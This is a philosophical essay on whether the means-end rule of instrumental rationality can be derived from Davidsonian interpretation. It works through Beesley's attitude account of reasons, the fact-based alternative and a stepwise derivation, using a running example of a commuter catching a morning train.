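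They obtained curves of this kind for fifteen of the nineteen students. Ten of the curves had the same general shape as the first student's, two bent the other way, and three were straight. A few days to several weeks later, the experimenters measured ten of the fifteen students again, and nine of the new curves closely resembled the old ones. They thought the tenth differed because the student was a foreigner who had some difficulty with English. That may well be right, and it illustrates the problem that Davidson later made central, that one can't infer a person's desires from his choices without assuming that he understood the offer.

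Nine out of ten is an encouraging result for anyone whose argument needs people to have stable desires, but the ten were students gambling for pennies. Economists at the time, including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Ellsberg, doubted that the measurements would hold for larger sums. By 1961 Suppes himself thought such studies were too fragile to support the claims people were making for utility theory. In a follow-up in early 1955, he and Davidson had offered seven music students gambles with classical records as prizes, and so many of the choices were circular that it was hard even to rank the records for each student. Moscati suggests that the records were too similar. If so, people may have few firm preferences except between things that clearly differ.

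The money gambles were easy to understand, and the students who faced the same pair twice stuck to their choice. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had found less consistency at Harvard in 1949. Their fifteen subjects, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen, bet on hands of poker dice, and would accept a bet on one occasion and refuse the same bet on another. Mosteller and Nogee counted a subject as indifferent to a bet that he accepted half the time, which treats the variation as scatter around a fixed preference rather than as a change in desire. It is hard to say whether that is a discovery or a convention, and separating a change in desire from a mistake is a further problem.

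Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith ran an experiment in which subjects chose between all the pairs from a small set of options, then did so again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that nobody noticed the repetition, and the experimenters held back all winnings until the end so that nobody could learn from results. At first there were circles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, but these gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. Making choices, even without reward or feedback, had evidently changed later choices. Davidson concluded that the theory he had spent years testing wrongly assumed that his subjects' preferences stayed the same during the tests.

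But when Davidson pooled all of a person's choices and took the option chosen more often in each pair as the one really preferred, he was surprised to find that almost no circles remained, even among the early sessions. It looked as though consistent values had been there from the start and the subjects had become better at acting on them. Davidson could not build a formal theory to explain this and gave up experimental psychology. His two short accounts of the experiment give neither the number of subjects nor how often the circles occurred, so it is weak evidence. It is still interesting because the same record supports both a story of changing preferences and a story of fixed ones that people expressed badly. Davidson concluded that anyone who attributes attitudes at all is bound to look for the consistent story. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes objects that Davidson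 separates psychology from physics more sharply than the practice of either warrants.

### Preferences made up on the spot

A good deal of later psychology suggests that people often have no fixed preference to express. The best-known evidence is preference reversal. Many people choose a near-certain $4 over a one-in-three chance of $16, but when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often ask more for the risky one, as if they preferred it. If people work out what they prefer when a question comes up, and work it out differently for different questions, then someone who assembles their answers into one ranking is describing a ranking they never had.

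Kim (2014), in *The locality and globality of instrumental rationality*, regards this as a serious challenge to the decision-theoretic picture, which demands coherence among all of a person's beliefs and desires. He replaces that demand with one that is local and relative to a goal. On such a view, a person choosing a bet needs coherent beliefs and desires about that choice, but her choice need not fit how she would price the bet. Kim then builds on this an account of wider coherence, in which people are rational to varying degrees.

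This offers some reassurance to a defender of the derivation. The means-end rule concerns one end and the means to it, so Mara's desire to be at work by nine has to last only from when she sets her alarm until she is on the train. It doesn't matter whether her ranking of Lisbon above Leeds would change from one afternoon to another. The infants, too, needed the circle's goal to last for only two short scenes.

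An interpreter who requires only local consistency rules out fewer patterns of choice, because fewer choices have to fit together. In the counting example, requiring consistency across all pairwise comparisons of five options rules out almost nine patterns in ten. With three options it rules out one in four, and with a single choice it rules out none. If the neighbour treats each morning as a separate case, Mara's Monday on the sofa means only that she wanted to stay at home that morning, so she has not broken the rule.

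It is also hard to say where one local region stops and the next begins. Kim's demand applies relative to a goal, but the neighbour is still trying to find out what Mara's goals are. If the neighbour may draw the boundaries after seeing what she does, the neighbour can put any awkward choice in its own region with a matching goal, which has the same effect as letting her desires change overnight. To avoid that, the neighbour must decide beforehand that the mornings belong together. The coherence Kim describes is also itself a minimal conception of instrumental rationality, so a philosopher who hopes to derive the means-end rule can't simply use that coherence as a premise.

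## Picking out the agent's reasons

Suppose the neighbour has attributed to Mara a stable desire to be at work by nine and a belief that the 7:10 will get her there. The proposal identifies her reasons with whatever makes her conduct interpretable. That could be the desire and the belief themselves, or it could be the fact that the train gets in before nine, which makes an early walk to the station sensible for someone with her desire. The difference matters whenever Mara is mistaken or uninformed.

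### Reasons as attitudes

Beesley takes reasons to be attitudes. Davidson took a similar view in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason for the action, and argued that it makes sense of the action and causes it. Mara's primary reason for walking to the station is her desire to be at work by nine and her belief that walking there will help.

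A primary reason explains something an agent has done. But people also have reasons to do things they never do, so Beesley asks which intentions *would* be rational, given a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He reaches his definition by correcting three earlier attempts.

| Given the desire and belief, intending the action is ... | Case that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| necessary for being rational | Someone wants cake and thinks the café and the supermarket equally good. She need not intend to go to either one in particular, yet she has a reason to go to each. |
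| sufficient for being rational | Someone wants a nice pint. One pub's beer is quite nice and another's is much nicer. Choosing the first pub isn't fully rational, but there is some reason to go there. |
| sufficient for being somewhat rational, because the action would at least partly satisfy the desire | Someone wants pipe tobacco. Picking up his wallet does not satisfy that desire at all, but he has a reason to pick it up. |
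| sufficient for being somewhat rational, because the action would at least partly satisfy the desire or contribute to satisfying it | None: this is the final version. |

Written out, the attitude version is:

A reason for an agent to do A is a set of the agent's attitudes that meets two conditions. First, the set contains a desire and at least one belief about how to satisfy it. Second, intending to do A at a time when the agent can do it is enough to make the agent at least somewhat rational with respect to the set.

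Mara's desire and her belief about the 7:10 form such a set, and they give her a reason to catch the train. Because the walk to the station alone doesn't get her to work, they give her a reason to walk there only with the last correction.

The clause about timing deals with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone is offered a large reward for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her ill, and she will receive the money in the morning whether or not she later drinks it. It may be rational for her to have the intention at midnight, but by the afternoon she has nothing to gain from drinking and so no reason to do it.

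Beesley is inclined to say that Mara has no reason to walk to the station if she knows she will lose her nerve at the ticket barrier and go home, because the walk would not actually contribute to anything. He thinks little depends on this, but it matters a good deal for the means-end rule. If he is right, Mara can avoid having a reason to take the first step simply by expecting to fail at the second, as Professor Procrastinate might.

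The definition mentions rationality rather than interpretability, and Beesley explains why with the example of Isabella, a brilliant composer who plays her own music badly when she is nervous. An audience can interpret her only if her attitudes fit together and she plays what she intends. On a bad night she plays the wrong notes and nobody can tell what she meant to play, but she still has every reason to play the notes she wrote. Beesley therefore bases reasons only on how attitudes fit together. This is right about Isabella, but it changes the proposal. Her conduct that night isn't interpretable, so her reasons are no longer whatever makes her conduct interpretable.

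### Reasons as facts

If someone asks Mara why she is hurrying, she will talk about the train, not her state of mind. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, argues that justification normally works this way. Going to a shop is justified by the fact that it sells milk, not by the belief that it does. He compares this to the rule that a football referee should blow the final whistle after ninety minutes of play, not counting injury time. A referee who blows after 85 minutes, wrongly thinking that time is up, has made a mistake. If the rule were to blow whenever he *believed* that time was up, he would have followed it.

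A belief is sometimes someone's reason, as in an example Stout takes from Jonathan Dancy. A climber believes that a cliff is crumbling, and knows that this belief will make her nervous and more likely to fall. The fact that she believes this is a reason for her to stay off the cliff, even if the rock is sound. The case is unusual, so it helps show that the state of the cliff is what normally counts against climbing. Maria Alvarez defends a general view of this kind in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (2018), arguing that all reasons are facts. She rejects both the view that reasons are mental and the compromise view that some are facts and others are false beliefs.

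The fact version of the proposal can be put like this:

A fact F is a reason for an agent to do A if the agent's doing A would make sense, given the agent's stable desires and a belief that F.

This wording is a reconstruction. The nearest published view is Alan Goldman's. According to Beesley, Goldman holds that reasons are facts that would affect how a coherent and relevantly informed agent tried to satisfy some desire. Goldman, however, explains the authority of reasons by the aim of action rather than by interpretation. On the fact version, Mara's reason to catch the 7:10 is that it gets her to work by nine. Her desire is not part of the reason, but without it the fact would give her no reason to catch the train.

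On Mark Schroeder's account, a reason is a fact that helps to explain why an action would promote something the agent desires. This gives the same answer without mentioning interpretation, but the two accounts differ in other cases. Suppose that Mara loves surprises and her colleagues have secretly arranged breakfast at the office. On Schroeder's account, the breakfast gives her a reason to go in, because it helps to explain why going in would promote something she wants. On the fact version it does not, because if she believed that the breakfast was there, it would no longer be a surprise. We could fix the definition by asking what makes sense to an observer who knows about the breakfast when Mara doesn't, but that observer would only be working out which actions satisfy her desires. The definition would then be the same as Schroeder's, and interpretation would have no role in it.

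Beesley thinks Schroeder's account misses something, and gives the example of a birthday party with one slice of cake left. John and Beesley both want it, but Beesley politely says he has had enough. He doesn't want John to take the cake, but he would be puzzled if John left it on the plate. Schroeder can explain this by saying that we all benefit when other people are predictable. Beesley objects that this makes interpretability a mere side effect of acting on one's reasons, whereas he thinks acting on one's reasons is essentially a matter of acting interpretably. He doesn't claim that this refutes Schroeder. The example shows that we want John's behaviour to make sense to us, but someone can want that without thinking that making sense is what counts in favour of taking the cake.

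In David Velleman's view, the agent herself makes sense of her action. She aims to know what she is doing, and her reasons are the things she could cite in a coherent explanation of it, like the elements of a story she is about to act out. The advantage is that her explanation comes before the action and can guide it, whereas the neighbour's comes afterwards. Elijah Millgram objected that Velleman's notion of making sense is too broad. Mara could explain her journey sociologically, by saying that people from her suburb take the early train, but this hardly seems to be a reason for taking it. Beesley avoids the problem by counting only the attribution of beliefs and desires as making sense of an action.

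### Petrol, an unknown express and an hour's sleep

In Bernard Williams's example, a man mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. On the attitude version, he has a reason to add tonic and drink it. On the fact version, he doesn't, because the glass doesn't contain gin, and the fact that it contains petrol makes it sensible for him to leave it alone.

Beesley knows that most philosophers will side with the fact version here. He replies cautiously that "reason" has two senses, one tied to what the agent believes and one that isn't, and that he is explaining only the first. But he also doubts that there are any reasons of the second kind. On this view, when we say that the man has a reason not to drink, we are strictly speaking wrong, because we credit him with a reason he would have if he knew what we know. Beesley argues that an agent's reasons must be able, at least in principle, to motivate him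 in his situation, and information he lacks can't do that.

This depends on how much "in principle" allows. If we count what the man could easily find out, such as by sniffing the glass, the petrol can motivate him and is a reason after all. Otherwise, he has no reason to put the glass down, even though he could easily smell the petrol. Beesley mentions but doesn't pursue another possibility, which he takes from Williams. An objective reason could be a set of attitudes that the agent *would* have if he had no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. That gives the right verdict about the petrol, but it identifies the man's reason with attitudes that he doesn't hold.

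The fact version also has trouble with this case, since the man's conduct is interpretable even though no fact about gin could be his reason for drinking. Dancy would say that he drinks it because, as he believes, it is gin, and that something that isn't so can explain an action. Stout finds this extraordinary, because a true explanation must consist of truths. He suggests instead that the belief describes how the man reasoned, namely on the assumption that the glass held gin. That seems the better answer, but it means that a false assumption makes the man interpretable, and the fact version does not count that assumption as a reason.

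The opposite problem arises when an agent is unaware of a relevant fact. Suppose the railway has added a 7:20 express that will get Mara to work at ten to nine, and the 7:10 is about to break down, but she knows neither fact. On the fact version she has a reason to wait for the express, while on the attitude version she has none until somebody tells her. Common sense favours the fact version, since if she asked a friend which train she had reason to take, she would want to hear about the express. But if she dawdled and caught it by luck, the neighbour couldn't make sense of her dawdling by pointing to a train she had never heard of.

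The attitude version fits what interpreters do, while the fact version fits what people want to know when they ask for advice. Neither version describes both what makes conduct interpretable and what counts in favour of it. Someone who prefers the fact version has to reword the first premise of the derivation so that reasons are whatever would make conduct interpretable if the agent knew about them.

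The two versions are more alike when an agent has two desires of different strength. Suppose Mara also wants another hour's sleep. On the attitude version, one of her reasons is her desire to be at work together with her belief about the train, and the other is her desire for sleep together with her belief about staying in bed. On the fact version, her reasons are that the train gets her to work and that staying in bed gives her another hour's sleep. On both versions we need to know which reason is stronger, which depends on what she wants more. They still differ in that the strength of a desire is part of the reason on the attitude version, but belongs to the desires in the background on the fact version.

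### Strength and overall reasons

According to Beesley, a reason is stronger, other things being equal, the stronger the desire, the more confident the belief, and the better the action would satisfy the desire. He gives no formula, but the decision theory he relies on multiplies value by probability. Suppose that being at work by nine is worth 10 to Mara and the extra hour in bed is worth 4, and that she is 90 per cent sure of the train and certain of the sleep. Then the strengths are

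$$0.9\times 10 = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times 4 = 4,$$

and her reason to catch the train is the stronger one.

Beesley tentatively adds that a reason may be weaker when there are many equally good ways of satisfying the desire. A hungry donkey with a thousand identical bales of hay might have only a thousandth of the reason to eat from any one bale that it would have if that bale were the only one. Beesley admits that he has no specific argument for this addition, and the account is better without it. If three trains were equally good, Mara's reason to catch each one would have a strength of 3, which is less than her reason to stay in bed, even though catching any of them would serve her better than staying there.

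For Beesley, an overall reason consists of all the agent's desires together with all her relevant beliefs about how to satisfy them, not just the strongest of these smaller reasons. She has an overall reason to do each thing in a plan that she expects to satisfy her desires as far as possible. If several plans are equally good, any of them will do. Oddly, this makes Mara's desire for sleep part of her overall reason to get up, but that does little harm if "overall reason" just means the verdict once everything has been counted.

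An action can be interpretable even when the agent has much more reason to do something else. If Mara stays in bed, the neighbour can make sense of that through her desire for sleep, even if she wanted to be at work much more. Beesley allows for this with a weaker principle, on which an intention has some rationality if the agent expects the action to promote what she wants, even if something else would promote it more. He treats this as the minimum that any interpretable action must meet.

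On this account, people also have a great many reasons. Someone with a faint desire to see the cat squirm has a reason to prod it. Beesley replies that such reasons are usually too weak for anyone to notice. The defence used earlier for the neighbour's car was that the reason exists but is heavily outweighed. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls this defence "swamped reasons" and applies it even to a thirsty hiker who could trade his child's soul to the Devil for a cold ale.

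He has another reply for cases in which it seems too much to say that the agent has even a swamped reason. Suppose a man longs for his estranged brother's respect, and a surgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. The man can say that he wanted respect he had earned, so the operation isn't a means to his end and he has no reason to agree to it. This is convincing in the brother's case, but an interpreter has to use it sparingly, because redescribing ends after the event, as with the drinks at the kiosk, can excuse the neglect of any means.

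### Explaining an action and favouring it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of an action that makes sense although nothing seems to favour it. Galahad hates Paraguayans and wants to destroy them. An acquaintance, hoping to make him harmless, has persuaded him that the best way to destroy them is to stick pins in a Paraguayan flag. Once we know this, we understand why he does it, but it is natural to say that there is no reason for him to do it. In *Acting without reasons*, Prades (2007) argues similarly that a person can act *for* reasons without *having* reasons to act. Prades thus rejects what philosophers normally assume, that when we rationalise someone's intention, we show the reasons she had for it.

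Beesley distinguishes good reasons from motivating ones. A man who plays roulette to get rich, while knowing that the odds are terrible, acts for a bad reason, because his other beliefs undermine his belief that playing will make him rich. But this distinction depends only on whether the agent's beliefs fit together. If Galahad's superstition fits everything else he believes, his reason counts as good. The fact version does better in this case, because sticking pins in a flag doesn't kill anyone. But if Galahad had a method that worked, the fact version would also imply that he had a reason to use it.

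A defender can begin by pointing out that making sense of an action is more than explaining it. Dancy observes that nervousness may explain why someone jumps at a loud noise, though she doesn't jump for a reason. If she takes beta-blockers before singing in public, her reason for taking them is that she is nervous. Only the second explanation presents the action as the thing to do from her point of view. Beliefs and desires also rank an action against the alternatives *before* anyone performs it. When Mara is choosing between the train and the bus, this ranking favours one option over the other, as we expect reasons to do. The defender can add that something counts in favour of an action only relative to what somebody wants. On that view, something counts in favour of Galahad's effective method, given his aim, but we have far better reasons of our own to stop him.

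This reply explains how desires and beliefs could serve as reasons in deliberation, and why we can understand a reason without sharing the desire behind it. But a burglar can rank getaway cars in the same way, and many people will deny that the ranking gives him any reason to take the fastest one. Beesley's answer relies on the further claim that interpretable creatures are committed by their nature to the standards behind such rankings.

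### What happens to moral reasons

If reasons always depend on what the agent wants, nobody has a reason that applies regardless of what she wants. Beesley accepts this. In his example, Judy has murdered Punch, and many people would say that she has a reason to tell the truth about it regardless of her desires. On his account, she has a reason to tell the truth only if doing so would serve something she cares about.

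He therefore has to find desires that could support moral reasons, that is, fairly strong and settled reasons to help others, avoid harming them, keep promises and promote just outcomes. His main candidate is the concern for others that comes from empathy. Drawing on the psychologist Martin Hoffman, he argues that children develop this concern into moral principles when adults point out the distress the children have caused, without frightening them so much that they stop listening.

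Not everyone is brought up like this. Beesley admits that someone who cares nothing for other people has no moral reasons of this kind, and someone who cares a little has only weak ones. He borrows a partial remedy from David Gauthier, who argued that even self-interested people can do better by accepting limits on how they treat one another, if others accept them too. This gives a selfish person a reason to keep most agreements, but it offers little protection to people too vulnerable to give anything in return.

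Schroeder hoped to avoid this drawback while still basing reasons on desires. He suggested that an action such as helping a stranger would slightly raise the chance of satisfying almost any desire, so that everyone has a reason to do it. To make the reason equally weighty for everyone, he denied that its weight depends on the strength of the desire. Beesley doubts that helping a stranger promotes nearly every desire, and asks about a person whose only desire is to avoid helping strangers. He also notes that Schroeder's view of weight threatens any theory built on decision theory, including Davidson's theory of interpretation. If people didn't weigh their options by how much they wanted the results, the neighbour couldn't use Mara's choices to work out what she wants.

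This problem comes from the account of reasons, not from the means-end rule. Hubin separates the claim that reasons pass from ends to means from the claim that all reasons ultimately come from desires, and one can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks that Judy must confess regardless of what she wants can still agree that, if Judy has reason to confess, she has reason to find a police station, but can't accept that interpretability explains *all* of Judy's reasons. Beesley could limit his account to reasons that depend on desires, but moral reasons would then need a separate explanation, and a naturalist would still have to say what makes them count in favour of anything.

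## Deriving the rule step by step

Whether Mara's reason is a pair of attitudes or a fact about the train, the proposal still has to get from that reason to a rule. In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's reason for an action is whatever makes the action interpretable, given the agent's stable desires.
2. If an agent desires E, it is interpretable for the agent to do what it believes to be a means to E.
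3. So anyone who stably desires E has a reason to take a means to E.
4. If a means is necessary for E, and no other desire outweighs the desire for E, then omitting the means while keeping the desire does not make sense.
5. So the agent must either take the means or give up E.

This derivation is a reconstruction. Beesley provides most of the material for it but does not try to prove a separate rule about means and ends.

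Mara wants to be at work by nine and believes that the 7:10 train will get her there. The neighbour can explain an early walk to the station by that desire and belief, so by the first three steps she has a reason to catch the train. She also believes that nothing else would get her there in time. As before, being at work by nine is worth 10 to her and an extra hour's sleep is worth 4. If she stays on the sofa while wanting to be at work as much as ever, her behaviour no longer fits the desires and beliefs the neighbour has attributed to her. According to the argument, she must therefore either catch the train or give up being there by nine.

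On the fact version of reasons, step 3 gives Mara a reason to catch the express even if she has never heard of it. We can't extend steps 4 and 5 in the same way, because if she wrongly believed the 7:25 bus would be quick enough, it would make perfect sense for her to let the train go, even though the train was the only way. The second half of the argument therefore applies only to means the agent *believes* are necessary.

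### A reason for every means

The first three steps give people a great many reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the job in Alaska, the traveller could take an expensive flight or sail for free on a merchant ship. If she wants the job, an observer could make sense of either journey, so she has a reason to fly and a reason to sail. That seems acceptable, because the cost of the flight can outweigh her reason to take it.

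This doesn't mean she has reason to do both. Under Raz's principle, someone with an undefeated reason for an action has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would achieve it, but only one. Step 3 doesn't include this limit, but interpretability suggests one. If the traveller is already at sea and has also bought a plane ticket for the same week, her wish to get to Alaska doesn't explain the ticket.

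Let $p$ be the chance, as the agent sees it, that E will come about if she takes an action, and $q$ the chance that it will come about if she doesn't, given what she has already settled. Her desire for E makes the action interpretable only if $p > q$. For example, a flight raises a traveller's chance of reaching Alaska from zero to near certainty if she hasn't arranged anything yet, but hardly raises it once she is at sea.

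The same comparison explains the case of the doctor's superfluous second drug. The encyclopedia points out that the doctor seems to have no reason to add the drug, however small the burden of adding it. This is because $p$ equals $q$ here, so there is no reason to add it. If there were a reason and the burden merely outweighed it, it would be odd for the doctor to seem to have no reason even when the burden is tiny.

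Trouble can also arise when reasons pass along a chain of means. In an example of Ryan Millsap's, Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but the giant loaf would leave no flour for the cake. If reasons pass from each link to the next, Kenny has a reason to bake the giant loaf, which would ruin his own display. Step 3 avoids this if we apply it only to the desire at the start of the chain, because baking the giant loaf makes the display less likely. Likewise, wanting to get to work gives Mara no reason to set fire to the station.

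This restriction has to be explicit. Once Kenny has decided to bake a loaf, he may come to want one, and applying step 3 to that new desire would give him a reason to bake the giant loaf after all. So E has to be something the agent wants for its own sake. Strictly speaking, that excludes Mara's being at work by nine, which she presumably wants in order to keep her job. We can still treat it as her end, as long as nothing she might do to arrive on time would get her sacked.

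Killing oneself to end the pangs of hunger is a harder case. Death would end them, so a hungry person has some reason to kill himself. The usual defence is that this reason is too heavily outweighed to mention, which Gertken and Kiesewetter have since disputed. The present account faces a further problem because it ties reasons to making sense. If a man with a sandwich in front of him killed himself, learning that he had been hungry wouldn't help anyone understand why, and they would look for some other desire. So step 2 appears to be false, because he did what he believed would end his hunger, but his desire to end it doesn't make sense of what he did.

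A defender could reply that an action is interpretable only if it fits all of the agent's desires taken together. The hungry man would then have no reason to kill himself, but Mara would also have no reason to stay in bed, and no agent would ever have a weaker reason that a stronger one outweighs. It is better to keep step 2 and let "interpretable" mean only that the action serves some desire the agent has. This makes the first premise less natural, because an action can be interpretable in this sense and still baffle everyone who sees it.

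### When an omission stops making sense

But step 4 is false in the thin sense of "makes sense." If Mara stays in bed, she serves her desire for sleep, so staying in bed makes sense even though she still wants to be at work. Step 4 needs a stricter sense, in which an action makes sense only if no alternative would better fit the agent's desires as a whole.

Beesley's final definition of a reason supplies the loose sense. His first definition, on which an intention must be *necessary* for being rational, was too strict as a definition of reasons, but it is close to what step 4 needs. It fits the case of someone who wants to go to Mars and believes that the only way is to board a spaceship.

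"Makes sense" therefore has a loose meaning in the argument's claims about reasons and a strict one in its claims about omissions. This isn't a fallacy, because step 4 is a new premise and isn't inferred from step 3. But someone can therefore agree that we have reasons to take the means to what we want and still reject the rest of the argument.

Step 4 also compares the wrong things. It asks whether another desire outweighs the desire for E, when it should ask whether another desire outweighs what the means would *contribute* to E. Let $v$ be the value that the agent sets on E, and $c$ the value of everything she would give up by taking the means. On the decision theory that Beesley and Davidson use, taking the means fits her desires better than omitting it when

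$$(p-q)\,v > c.$$

For a necessary means, $q$ is zero. When Mara is 90 per cent sure of the train, the result is the same as before, with catching it worth 9 and the sleep worth 4. Now suppose the line is so unreliable that she gives the 7:10 only a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time. It is still her only way of getting to work, and she still wants to be there much more than she wants to sleep, so according to step 4 it would make no sense to stay in bed. But catching the train is now worth only 3, less than the sleep, and the neighbour would easily understand why she stayed at home. Catching the train is worth more than the sleep only if its chance of arriving in time is above 40 per cent.

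The corrected condition also allows for ordinary reluctance. In an example from Finlay's *Motivation to the Means*, someone wants a soda from a vending machine, but his only coins are commemorative quarters that he prizes. He can reasonably keep the coins and go on wanting the soda, even though he believes he must spend them to get it. His behavior isn't puzzling, because the coins matter more to him than the drink.

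So far the argument has hardly depended on Mara's desires staying the same. An interpreter may need many occasions to discover a desire, but a desire that lasts ten minutes can give someone a reason for those ten minutes. Step 4 depends on this stability more, as an example from a Rhodes University master's thesis helps to show (Hoffmann 2009, *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*). In the example, adapted from James Skidmore, a man called Castro announces that he wants to go swimming at the weekend. He knows that swimming involves getting wet, but he refuses to get into the dam, the sea or the pool, and goes on talking about how glorious it would be to swim. Hoffmann concludes that we can't understand him as having the end of swimming, though we might take him to be wishing he could swim, or enjoying the thought of it.

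Although that is a natural conclusion about Castro, step 4 is about someone who keeps an end and omits a necessary means, and Hoffmann's interpreter stops attributing the end to such a person. As Beesley notes, an interpreter can always reinterpret incoherence as the product of unusual beliefs or motives, at least up to a point. If the interpreter may do this one morning at a time, every omission will make sense as a change of desire, and no conduct will ever count as keeping the end and omitting the means.

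We can count what stability adds. On each of five working mornings, Mara either catches the train or doesn't, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible records of her week. Suppose her beliefs and other desires stay the same, and she has no other use for the train.

| What the neighbour assumes about her desire to be at work by nine | Records that fit exactly |
|---|---|
| It may come and go overnight | All 32 |
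| It is the same all week | 2: she catches the train every day, or never |

A week with four trains and one morning on the sofa fits the first assumption perfectly and the second not at all. If the neighbour insists that Mara's desire was the same all week, then either she wanted to be at work throughout and did something that didn't fit on one morning, or she never wanted to be there and did something that didn't fit on four. The first description is clearly better, and it includes an omission that her desires don't explain. Step 4 is about omissions of this kind, and this one appears only because the neighbour has ruled out an overnight change of desire. The claim that Mara still wanted to be at work on the fifth morning follows from a condition that the neighbour placed on the interpretation before looking at what she did.

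### Which version of the rule follows

The first three steps establish that people have *some* reason to take the means to what they want, which other reasons can outweigh. To see what the last two establish, let $E$ ("Mara has the end") and $M$ ("she takes the means") stand as before, and let $B$ stand for "she believes that the means is necessary". Let $I$ stand for "in every pattern of attitudes and conduct that makes sense in the strict way". Where the corrected condition holds, step 4 amounts to

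$$I\,\neg(E \land B \land \neg M), \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad I\,(\neg E \lor \neg B \lor M).$$

This has the form of the wide version of the rule, with $I$ in place of "ought". Replacing $I$ with "ought" requires a further argument that people ought to make sense.

The formula shows that step 5 leaves out a way of complying. Mara can take the train, give up the end, or stop believing that the train is necessary. A standard objection to the wide version is that it treats talking oneself out of a well-founded belief as no worse than catching the train. An interpretivist can answer this better than most, because interpretation constrains beliefs as well as desires. Beesley lists several assumptions of Davidson's theory, including that agents form the beliefs they take to have the most evidence. Mara has known the timetable for a year. If she suddenly became convinced at 6:55 that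 the 7:25 bus would do, the neighbour would find that as hard to make sense of as her staying on the sofa.

The same reasoning applies to giving up the end. Step 5 allows Mara to comply by no longer wanting to be at work by nine, but step 4 assumed that her desire stays the same. If it must stay the same for the whole period, dropping it on Monday breaks one of the conditions of interpretation, and she can comply only by catching the train. For the wide version to follow, the account must count some changes of desire as real without allowing a change of desire to explain every omission.

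It may look as if strict stability would at least give us the narrow version, on which Mara ought to catch the train simply because she has the end. It does not. That her desire *does not* change is a different claim from the claim that it *cannot* change, and only the second would deprive her of the option of giving up the end. Even if we grant that people ought to make sense, we still need a further premise to get from the wide version to the narrow one:

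$$O(\neg E \lor M),\quad O(E)\quad\Rightarrow\quad O(M).$$

(For simplicity, this takes her belief about the train as settled.) The premise $O(E)$ is that Mara ought to have the end of being at work by nine. Nothing in the argument supports this premise, since the argument starts from whatever desires she has. If no such premise were needed, wanting to be on time would be enough to oblige her to take her neighbour's car.

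There is also a gap between desires and ends. Steps 1 to 4 are about what Mara wants, while "giving up E" sounds like something she decides to do. Wallace (2001) argues that the proper counterpart of belief in action is choice or decision, not desire. If he is right, we shouldn't expect desires to meet the kind of consistency we demand of beliefs. Finlay doubts that there is any norm about means and ends, but says that if there were one, it would apply to people who intend an end, not to those who merely desire it.

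A defender could close this gap by adding that anyone who wants E more than what she would have to give up for it, and believes she can get it, is set on bringing it about. This is plausible for Mara on most mornings, but it isn't true in general, because people can want one thing most and still be undecided.

The opposite case causes more trouble. Suppose Mara firmly intends to be at work by nine but has slept so badly that an extra hour in bed is worth 12 to her. She knows that she must now intend to catch the train, but she doesn't intend to, and she hasn't dropped her plan. By the usual standard she is incoherent, but step 4 doesn't apply to her because the sleep is worth more to her than the train. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* observes that philosophers who accept requirements of coherence rarely deny that this rule is one of them. So even if we grant its premises, the derivation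 misses a case that most of these philosophers would count as a breach of the rule. It covers people who fail to do what they most want, but not people who fail to carry out plans they would be better off abandoning.

### Whether the argument assumes the rule

A critic may suspect that the argument yields the rule only because the definition of "desire" already contains it. On the definition used from the beginning, a desire for something disposes an agent to do what it believes will bring that thing about. Stalnaker gives a similar definition in *Inquiry* (1984), where to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If that is what a desire is, step 2 is true by definition. When the neighbour attributes to Mara a desire to be at work, he or she thereby attributes to her a tendency to do what she believes will get her there.

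Finlay defends a similar connection against Thomas Nagel and Korsgaard. Nagel found it mysterious that thirst, which moves people to drink, could also move someone to put a coin in a slot. Korsgaard thought we could imagine a being that worked out the means to its ends but was not moved to take them. Both concluded that desire for an end can't by itself motivate an agent to take the means, and that the agent must also recognise a rational norm.

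Finlay replies that this misdescribes what it is to desire something. A mother may desire that her children be happy, but "that my children are happy" is not something she can do. Her desire can only motivate her to *make* it so, and a means is a way of making it so. Someone who wasn't motivated towards anything they believed to be a means would not desire the end. The motivation may never lead to action. A man secretly in love with his brother's wife might do nothing about it, yet still find himself counting the distance from her as a point against a job abroad. So Finlay identifies desiring with mental activity aimed at bringing something about, and rejects purely dispositional definitions like Stalnaker's.

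He then concludes that if wanting an end already involves being moved towards the means, we don't need a norm to explain why people take them, because that is just how desires work. The derivation needs almost the opposite conclusion.

The definition therefore doesn't establish the rule by itself. It guarantees step 2, that Mara tends to do what will get her to work, but not that anything *counts in favour* of her catching the train. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks it has a reason to. To get from Mara's tendency to a reason, the derivation needs the first premise, which identifies reasons with whatever makes conduct interpretable.

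Hoffmann makes a different charge, that interpretation itself relies on the rule as a norm. In the thesis's main example, Xoli drinks coffee instead of tea every morning, and an economist explains this by her preference for coffee. Economists usually regard such explanations as purely descriptive. But unless we assume that Xoli drinks coffee to satisfy a preference for it, her habit is equally good evidence of a preference for tea, or for roast beef. So anyone who explains her choice by her preference already relies on a rule that connects means with ends.

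Hoffmann then argues that this rule must be normative. We explain an action by a reason when we show that something weighed in its favour, and considerations can do this well or badly, for instance when they rest on a false belief. A purely descriptive principle would only record what agents always do, so it couldn't account for doing this better or worse. If that is right, the neighbour relied on a norm about means and ends before the derivation began. Hoffmann has in mind the modest norm that having an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it, but this is almost exactly what step 3 is supposed to prove.

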